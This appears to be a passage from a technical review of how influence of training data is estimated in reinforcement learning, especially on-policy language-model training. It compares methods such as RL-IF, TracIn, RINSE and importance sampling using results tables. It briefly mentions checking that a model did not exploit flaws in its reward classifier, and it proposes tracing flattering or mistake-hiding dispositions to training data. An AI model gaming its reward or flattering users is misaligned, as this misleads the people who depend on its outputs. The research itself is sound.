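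A buffer may also hold only prompts. *Prompt replay* (2026) stores prompts that the model answers correctly about half the time and has the current model write new responses to them. Training stays on-policy, and a prompt can accumulate influence over many rounds, but each response is used only in the round that produced it.

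## Which techniques work in on-policy language-model training

Most of the methods described so far rely on a fixed dataset, a replay buffer or a Q-function. On-policy language-model training usually has none of these, but parts of the methods still work.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out (LOO) is still useful as a definition of influence. Liu and colleagues define RL-LOO, a regenerated-future influence, as the effect of leaving out one use of a record and letting the changed policy collect its own later data.

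Leave-one-out (LOO) influence is infeasible to compute for a whole training run. In the language-model experiment, training lasts 300 rounds, and each round makes four passes over 64 responses. LOO would need a separate rerun for each of these 76,800 uses of a response.

Even with small simulated robots, Liu and colleagues found that deleting one record changed the policy too little to distinguish from the randomness of training. They instead deleted 100 random groups of 4,096 records, one group at a time, and retrained 32 times without each group. With three random seeds, this took 9,600 retrainings per robot, each only two rounds long.

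*Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also defines influence in terms of deletion, as the effect of removing a training example on the final training reward. It estimates this effect with a first-order approximation instead of retraining. An example here is an item in the training set, typically a prompt with a checkable answer, which can come up in many rounds.

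### The formulas for fitted Q-evaluation

The exact formulas of Gottesman and colleagues require a fixed batch, a fixed policy, and a Q-function that is linear or averages over neighbours. Language-model training changes both the policy and the batch in every round. GRPO has no value estimate, and PPO's critic is a neural network that estimates the value of states rather than actions.

Averaging over neighbours also fails. Because a state includes all the text so far, two responses to one prompt share a state only until they first differ. After that, each state usually has one record, so the average over its neighbours is that record's own outcome. A researcher could measure distance between texts in some other way, but the choice of distance would then determine the result, as it could with the hospital patients.

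The rule for averages carries over to GRPO, where each response's advantage depends on the mean reward of its group. If 4 of 16 responses are correct and the trainer deletes a correct one, recomputing the advantages changes them for the other 15 responses.

| | All 16 responses | One correct response deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Advantage of each other correct response | 1.73 | 2.00 |
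| Advantage of each wrong response | −0.58 | −0.50 |

This calculation is exact and doesn't involve running the model. It gives the influence of the deleted response on the advantages of the other responses, but not on the model trained with those advantages.

The linear formulas could also work on PPO's critic within one round, while the batch is fixed. An engineer could freeze all but the critic's last layer, refit that layer to the round's data, and compute exactly how much each record moves the estimated values. None of the studies cited here has tried this. The method would explain only the critic's estimates and not the model's answers. Still, errors in those estimates can badly damage training, as the work on PPO below shows.

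### Importance sampling

Language-model training provides the exact probability of every logged action, which hospital records lack. An analyst can therefore use an old model's responses to estimate how well a new model would do, and calculate each response's influence on that estimate with a one-line formula.

Long responses cause the same difficulty as long trajectories. The table shows the effect on 1,000 logged responses if the new model's log-probability for each token differs from the old model's by about 0.05, up or down at random. Its last column uses the standard approximation for weights of this kind, $1000\,e^{-0.05^2 n}$ for $n$ tokens, with a minimum of one.

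| Tokens per response | Typical factor by which a weight varies | Responses that effectively count |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.3 | about 930 |
| 1,000 | 5 | about 80 |
| 10,000 | 150 | 1 |

With responses of 10,000 tokens, one response has almost all the influence on the estimate because of its weight, not because its text is unusual. The formula is therefore useful for short responses and closely related models, but not for long chains of reasoning.

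It also measures how much an evaluation depends on a response, not how much the response changed the model during training. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does estimate effects on training. It scores training data with responses collected in advance, so the current model doesn't have to write new ones for every score. Rege classes this method as a surrogate close to the case where logs are enough, but not as an estimate of the regenerated-future influence itself.

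### Turn-over dropout

Turn-over dropout (ToD) needs a mask for each item from the first update onwards, but a pretrained language model has already been trained without masks. Someone who only wants to know the influence of the reinforcement-learning stage could still introduce masks at the start of that stage.

Many trainers also freeze the language model and train only small added matrices called adapters, as Liu and colleagues did in their language-model experiment. Kobayashi and colleagues masked adapters in their BERT classifier, which slightly reduced accuracy. Masking an adapter has an advantage over masking a robot policy, because the half of the adapter that remains is still attached to a complete language model.

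None of the studies cited here masks an adapter during reinforcement learning on a language model, so this idea is untested. At least three problems would come up:

- **Choosing what gets a mask.** Standard GRPO uses each response once, so a mask for each response would mark a single update. Prompts return in later rounds, and a mask for each group of prompts would probably give a stronger signal. The score would then refer to the prompts and not to any particular response.
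- **Probability ratios.** The full adapter writes the responses, but the masked adapter trains on them. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.50 when the full adapter wrote it and has 0.35 under the mask. Its ratio starts at 0.7, outside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. If the response was bad, the token gets no push at all, whereas the same token in a good response does. The trainer could recompute the stored probabilities under the mask, which takes an extra forward pass, but the masked adapter would still be learning from text that a somewhat different model wrote.
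- **Later responses.** As in replay agents, a prompt group would also influence the data collected after it, and the flipped mask can't remove that influence.

Masking could also make the final model worse, and Hiraoka and colleagues needed a special network design to limit this effect in much smaller agents.

| Technique | What it needs | Does on-policy language-model training supply it? | Where that leaves it |
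|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | A rerun for each deletion | In principle, but with far too many reruns | A definition that cheaper methods can aim at |
| Closed-form fitted Q-evaluation | A fixed batch and policy, and a linear or neighbour-averaging Q-function | Only within one round, and only for a critic | Untested on critics, unsuitable for the model itself |
| Importance sampling | Logged responses and their probabilities | Yes | Usable for short responses, and only to examine an evaluation |
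| Turn-over dropout | Masks from the first update, and items that return | Only if the trainer masks adapters and reuses prompts | Untested |
| Gradient-based scores | The gradient of each record's loss | Yes, at some cost | In use on models of up to 8 billion parameters |

### Gradient scores within one round

Hiraoka and colleagues argued that gradient-based influence methods do not directly apply to reinforcement learning. This fairly describes classical influence functions, which assume that training has converged on fixed targets. Later researchers used TracIn, a simpler method that only estimates how much an update on one record changed a chosen measure.

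Let $\ell(z,\theta)$ be the objective that training tries to increase on record $z$, and let $f(\theta)$ be the measure. The score for one update is the dot product of their gradients:

$$\text{score}(z) = \nabla f(\theta) \cdot \nabla \ell(z, \theta).$$

If the gradients are (1, 2) for the measure and (3, −1) for the record, the score is 3 − 2 = 1, so a small step that favours the record also raises the measure. A negative score means the step lowers the measure.

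Hu and colleagues apply this within a single round of PPO. Their substitute for the return is

$$f(\theta) = \text{average of } \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \hat A(s,a),$$

where $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage and the average runs over the round's own records, so the scores need no extra data. Their training algorithm computes all scores at the start of the round. At that point PPO's probability ratios equal 1 and the clipping has no effect. If the critic's loss and any bonus for randomness are left aside, the score of record $i$ among $n$ records becomes

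$$\text{score}_i = \hat A_i \cdot \frac1n \sum_j \hat A_j\, k_{ij}, \qquad k_{ij} = \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i) \cdot \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j).$$

The number $k_{ij}$ is large when the same change to the network would make both actions more likely. A record therefore gets a high score when its advantage agrees with those of similar records.

Suppose a buffer has three records of nearly the same move, with $k = 1$ for a record with itself and 0.9 between different records. Two have an estimated advantage of 1 and the third has −1. The first two each score 1/3, and the third scores about −0.27. A filter that removes low scores would drop the third record, which helps if its estimate is wrong but discards the only accurate record if the other two are wrong.

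Hu and colleagues found that harmful records tended to have bad advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, they compared the estimates with averages over many simulated continuations. Many of the lowest-scoring records had advantage estimates with the wrong sign and large errors.

Removing the most harmful records before each update cut by 20% to 67% the rounds needed to match ordinary PPO on control tasks. Removing every record with a negative score was often worse than removing only some, probably because influences don't simply add up. In training the language model GPT-Neo 2.7B to write less toxic text, the filter dropped about half the records and cut total running time to roughly a quarter.

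Liu and colleagues later ran the same filter with the same model on a similar toxicity task, but removed only 10% of the records, and found it only slightly faster than ordinary training. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, so a score doesn't estimate what would have happened without the record.

### Following an effect across rounds

Liu and colleagues extend this approach to several rounds with an estimator called RL-IF. It starts from the shift $\Delta$ in the network's parameters caused by skipping one use of a record, then follows that shift through the rest of training.

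Immediately after the skipped use, $\Delta$ is the step that the record would have caused, with its sign reversed. Every later gradient step changes the shift as follows:

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = A\,\Delta_{\text{old}} + B\,\Delta_{\text{start of round}}.$$

The matrix $A$ describes the optimization effect, which arises because a shifted network computes different gradients on the same data. It equals $I - \frac{\eta}{b} H$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $b$ the batch size and $H$ the sum of the second derivatives of the loss over the batch. The matrix $B$ describes the sampling effect, which arises because a shifted policy collects different data. It is zero for the rest of the round in which the record was used, because that round's data has already been collected. The influence estimate is the gradient of the measure multiplied by the last $\Delta$.

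In a network with one parameter, $A$ and $B$ are numbers. If $A = 0.8$ and each round has two gradient steps, one round multiplies the shift by $0.8^2 + 0.8B + B$.

| Sampling term $B$ | Factor per round | Share of the shift left after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignored) | 0.64 | 11% |
| −0.1 | 0.46 | 2% |
| +0.1 | 0.82 | 37% |
| −0.5 | −0.26 | −0.1% |

A modest sampling term changes the answer several-fold within five rounds, and a large one can reverse its sign. Omitting this term could therefore cause the kind of error Rege describes for frozen data. Liu and colleagues nevertheless argue that researchers can often ignore $B$, which reduces the computation.

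One argument is a theorem that bounds the error from leaving $B$ out. The bound grows slowly with the number of rounds, but only if the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the record was used. If the rate stays constant, the paper's more general bound compounds, so an error of at most 5% per round would allow a total of about 10% after two rounds and more than 1,000% after 50.

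The theorem also requires the product of the learning rate, the number of gradient steps in a round, and the largest curvature of the loss to be below 1. On Ant, one of the two robots in the main test, the learning rate is 0.0001, a round has at least 20 steps, and the measured curvature is about 2,400. The product is at least about 4.8, so the theorem doesn't apply to Ant, and only experiments support ignoring $B$ there.

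### How well RL-IF agrees with retraining

In the main test, Liu and colleagues added up the scores in each of the 100 deleted groups of 4,096 records. They compared the resulting ranking of the groups with the ranking from retraining, in which the changed policy collected new data. A rank correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no relation.

| Scores | Ant | HalfCheetah |
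|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF without the sampling term | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF with the sampling term | 0.192 | 0.218 |

RL-IF does better than TracIn on both robots, and the sampling term makes almost no difference. But the correlations are low. A correlation of 0.2 means one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other.

Noise in the retraining results may explain part of this, even with 32 runs per group. A second set of 32 runs would show how consistent those results are, which limits the correlation any method could reach. Estimates agreed much more closely with retraining when Liu and colleagues held later data fixed and deleted records without resampling. In that test, RL-IF followed the true effects well for up to five rounds, and TracIn for only one. New data therefore seems to cause the difficulty, either because it adds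 noise or because RL-IF misses some of its effect.

The near-identical correlations could mean that the sampling effect is small, or that the computed term captures too little of it. There is reason to suspect the second. The exact sampling term needs the joint probability of each state and action under the policy, but Liu and colleagues use only the probability of the action given the state. This approximation leaves out how a robot's earlier actions in the episode affect its current state.

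Liu and colleagues got a different result on FrozenLake, where they compared scores with the effects of deleting single records over two rounds, again with new data.

| Scores | Correlation with retraining on FrozenLake |
|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.54 ± 0.17 |
| RL-IF without the sampling term | 0.46 ± 0.16 |
| RL-IF with the sampling term | 0.69 ± 0.04 |

The sampling term helps on average in FrozenLake, although the uncertainties for the other two methods are wide. Without it, RL-IF did no better than TracIn. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference from the robot tasks to FrozenLake's higher learning rate and much flatter loss. They propose a diagnostic that multiplies the learning rate by the sensitivity of the sampled data and divides by the curvature. Its value is about 18,000 times larger for FrozenLake than for Ant.

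The diagnostic doesn't follow from Liu and colleagues' theorem, in which higher curvature loosens the bound. The evidence for it also comes from only three tasks. They report no value for a language model, so it isn't known which case language-model training resembles. They say that the sampling effect need not be small everywhere, and that the question of when it dominates remains open.

These results are consistent with Rege's proof that the regenerated-future influence can't, in general, be determined from frozen data. RL-IF computes its sampling term by assuming the policy affects later data only through its known action probabilities, and logs can be enough in that case. However, the evidence for leaving the term out covers two rounds on two robots, while a language-model run may have hundreds.

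### Filtering with RL-IF

Liu and colleagues also built a training method on RL-IF, which they call RINSE. It works on a short window of rounds:

1. Train as usual for up to five rounds, stopping early if the average return falls, and keep all the records.
2. Score each record by its estimated effect on the policy at the end of the window, without the sampling term.
3. Remove the most harmful records, 10% in most tasks.
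4. Return to the policy from the start of the window and train again on what is left, with a penalty that limits how far the policy drifts.

Across six control tasks, RINSE needed on average 42.8% fewer rollouts than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance. On Ant, it raised the best average return from 734 to 1,643, with a standard error of about 400. Training and scoring a second time makes each round take 62% to 128% longer, so RINSE saves less time than data. It reached its target sooner than ordinary PPO in four tasks, but took about 3% longer on Ant and 16% longer on FrozenLake.

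This is evidence that the scores are useful for choosing data, but it doesn't show that they are accurate, because the filter works as long as the worst records score near the bottom. The second pass also gives RINSE a kind of hindsight, because the policy used to score the records has had several more rounds of training than the one that collected the earliest records.

For the toxicity test, Liu and colleagues trained adapters on GPT-Neo 2.7B. The model continued short prompts with 30 tokens, and a hate-speech classifier supplied the reward. They used two-round windows and removed 10% of the records. RINSE reached a given level of toxicity on test prompts more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as the one-round filter of Hu and colleagues, although each step took about 1.5 times as long as in ordinary training. At the same toxicity, its text was at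 least as fluent and varied.

Liu and colleagues scored the test responses with a second classifier to check that the model hadn't just learned to exploit flaws in the reward classifier. The second classifier comes from a toolkit for Danish, while the test prompts are English Wikipedia comments, so its scores are doubtful. Toxicity also fell faster with RINSE during training, which used an English reward classifier. Neither result shows how accurate the influence scores are on a language model, because they compared those scores with retraining only on control tasks.

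### Scoring data for reasoning

Most reinforcement learning on language models now aims to improve reasoning, and several groups have adapted influence scores for this purpose. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) adapts TracIn. It scores each response by comparing the gradient of its PPO loss with the gradient of a supervised loss on a validation set of worked solutions that people prefer. The trainer discards responses with negative scores and weights the rest in proportion to their scores.

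Ignoring the critic's part, a response's score at the start of a round is its advantage times its similarity to the worked solutions, token by token. A correct response that uses an unusual method may therefore get a low score, because making it more likely does little to make the standard solution more likely.

Shu and colleagues tested the method on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and on tasks in mathematics, physics and social reasoning. It did significantly better than the alternatives in 36 of 45 comparisons. With the method, the largest model correctly answered 68.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 55.7% with ordinary PPO. Using the scores worked better than discarding a random half of the responses, so the scores are informative. The reported uncertainty comes from running each trained model five times, so it leaves out variation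 between training runs.

They also examined responses that reached a correct answer through bad reasoning, such as wrong intermediate steps, nonsense or missing steps. GPT-4o sorted the responses, and its labels matched human judgment on 93 of the 100 checked by hand. Bad reasoning was more common among responses with negative scores than among those with positive scores. This is expected, since the score rewards similarity to complete worked solutions, and it doesn't show that the method could find bad reasoning that looks like a textbook answer.

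Zhu and colleagues use influence functions to select the most influential training data for the current model in each stage of training. They compress each gradient with random projections, since a gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the method cut the number of training steps, though not necessarily the running time, by a factor of 2.66 while using only 10% of the data in each stage.

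Tan and colleagues describe their estimator, RFT-Inf, as the first designed for reinforcement learning data. That could be true only for language-model fine-tuning, since Gottesman and colleagues estimated the influence of transitions in 2020 and Hiraoka and colleagues estimated that of replay experiences in 2024.

*Behavior Injection* (2025) uses influence to explain why some models learn faster than others during reinforcement learning. It combines the advantages with a measure of how strongly a training step on one group of responses affects other data. Computing this measure exactly requires dot products between gradients as large as the model, which the paper calls intractable for a large dataset, so it uses an approximation. A model that had first learned certain reasoning behaviours from examples had a larger estimated influence per step, and its reward grew fastest.

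### Measures of behaviour

The measure determines what an influence score can explain, and these studies use fairly narrow ones.

| Study | What it scores | Effect it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | A record in one round | Probability of one action, or a substitute for return |
| Liu and colleagues | One use of a record | A substitute for return |
| Shu and colleagues | A response | Loss on worked solutions |
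| Tan and colleagues | A training example | Final training reward |
| Zhu and colleagues | Training data for the next stage | The training objective |

None of these studies traces a broad disposition, such as a tendency to flatter users or hide mistakes, back to the responses that produced it. The toxicity experiments come closest, but toxicity is also the reward in them, so the scores only identify responses that help or hinder the training goal. Shu and colleagues found bad reasoning, but they added that label after scoring.

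A study of dispositions might begin like the driving experiment of Hu and colleagues, who followed the records that made one action more likely across many rounds. Early in training, these were records in which that action had a positive advantage, or another action had a negative one, almost regardless of the situation. Later, most came from situations similar to the one under study, with the car close behind another. When learning was nearly complete, the influence scores were small and mostly noise.

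For a language model, a researcher could replace the single action with paired answers, such as one flattering and one honest answer to each of several hundred questions, and measure the average difference in log-probability between the two answers in each pair. This is untested, and its accuracy would depend on the chosen pairs, because a model can flatter in ways they don't include.

A disposition may also come from thousands of responses that each contribute very little, over hundreds of rounds. Adding up one-round scores across those rounds would leave out how an early change in the model alters the responses it writes later. RL-IF can track this effect, but so far it has been applied to a language model for only two rounds at a time, without the sampling term.
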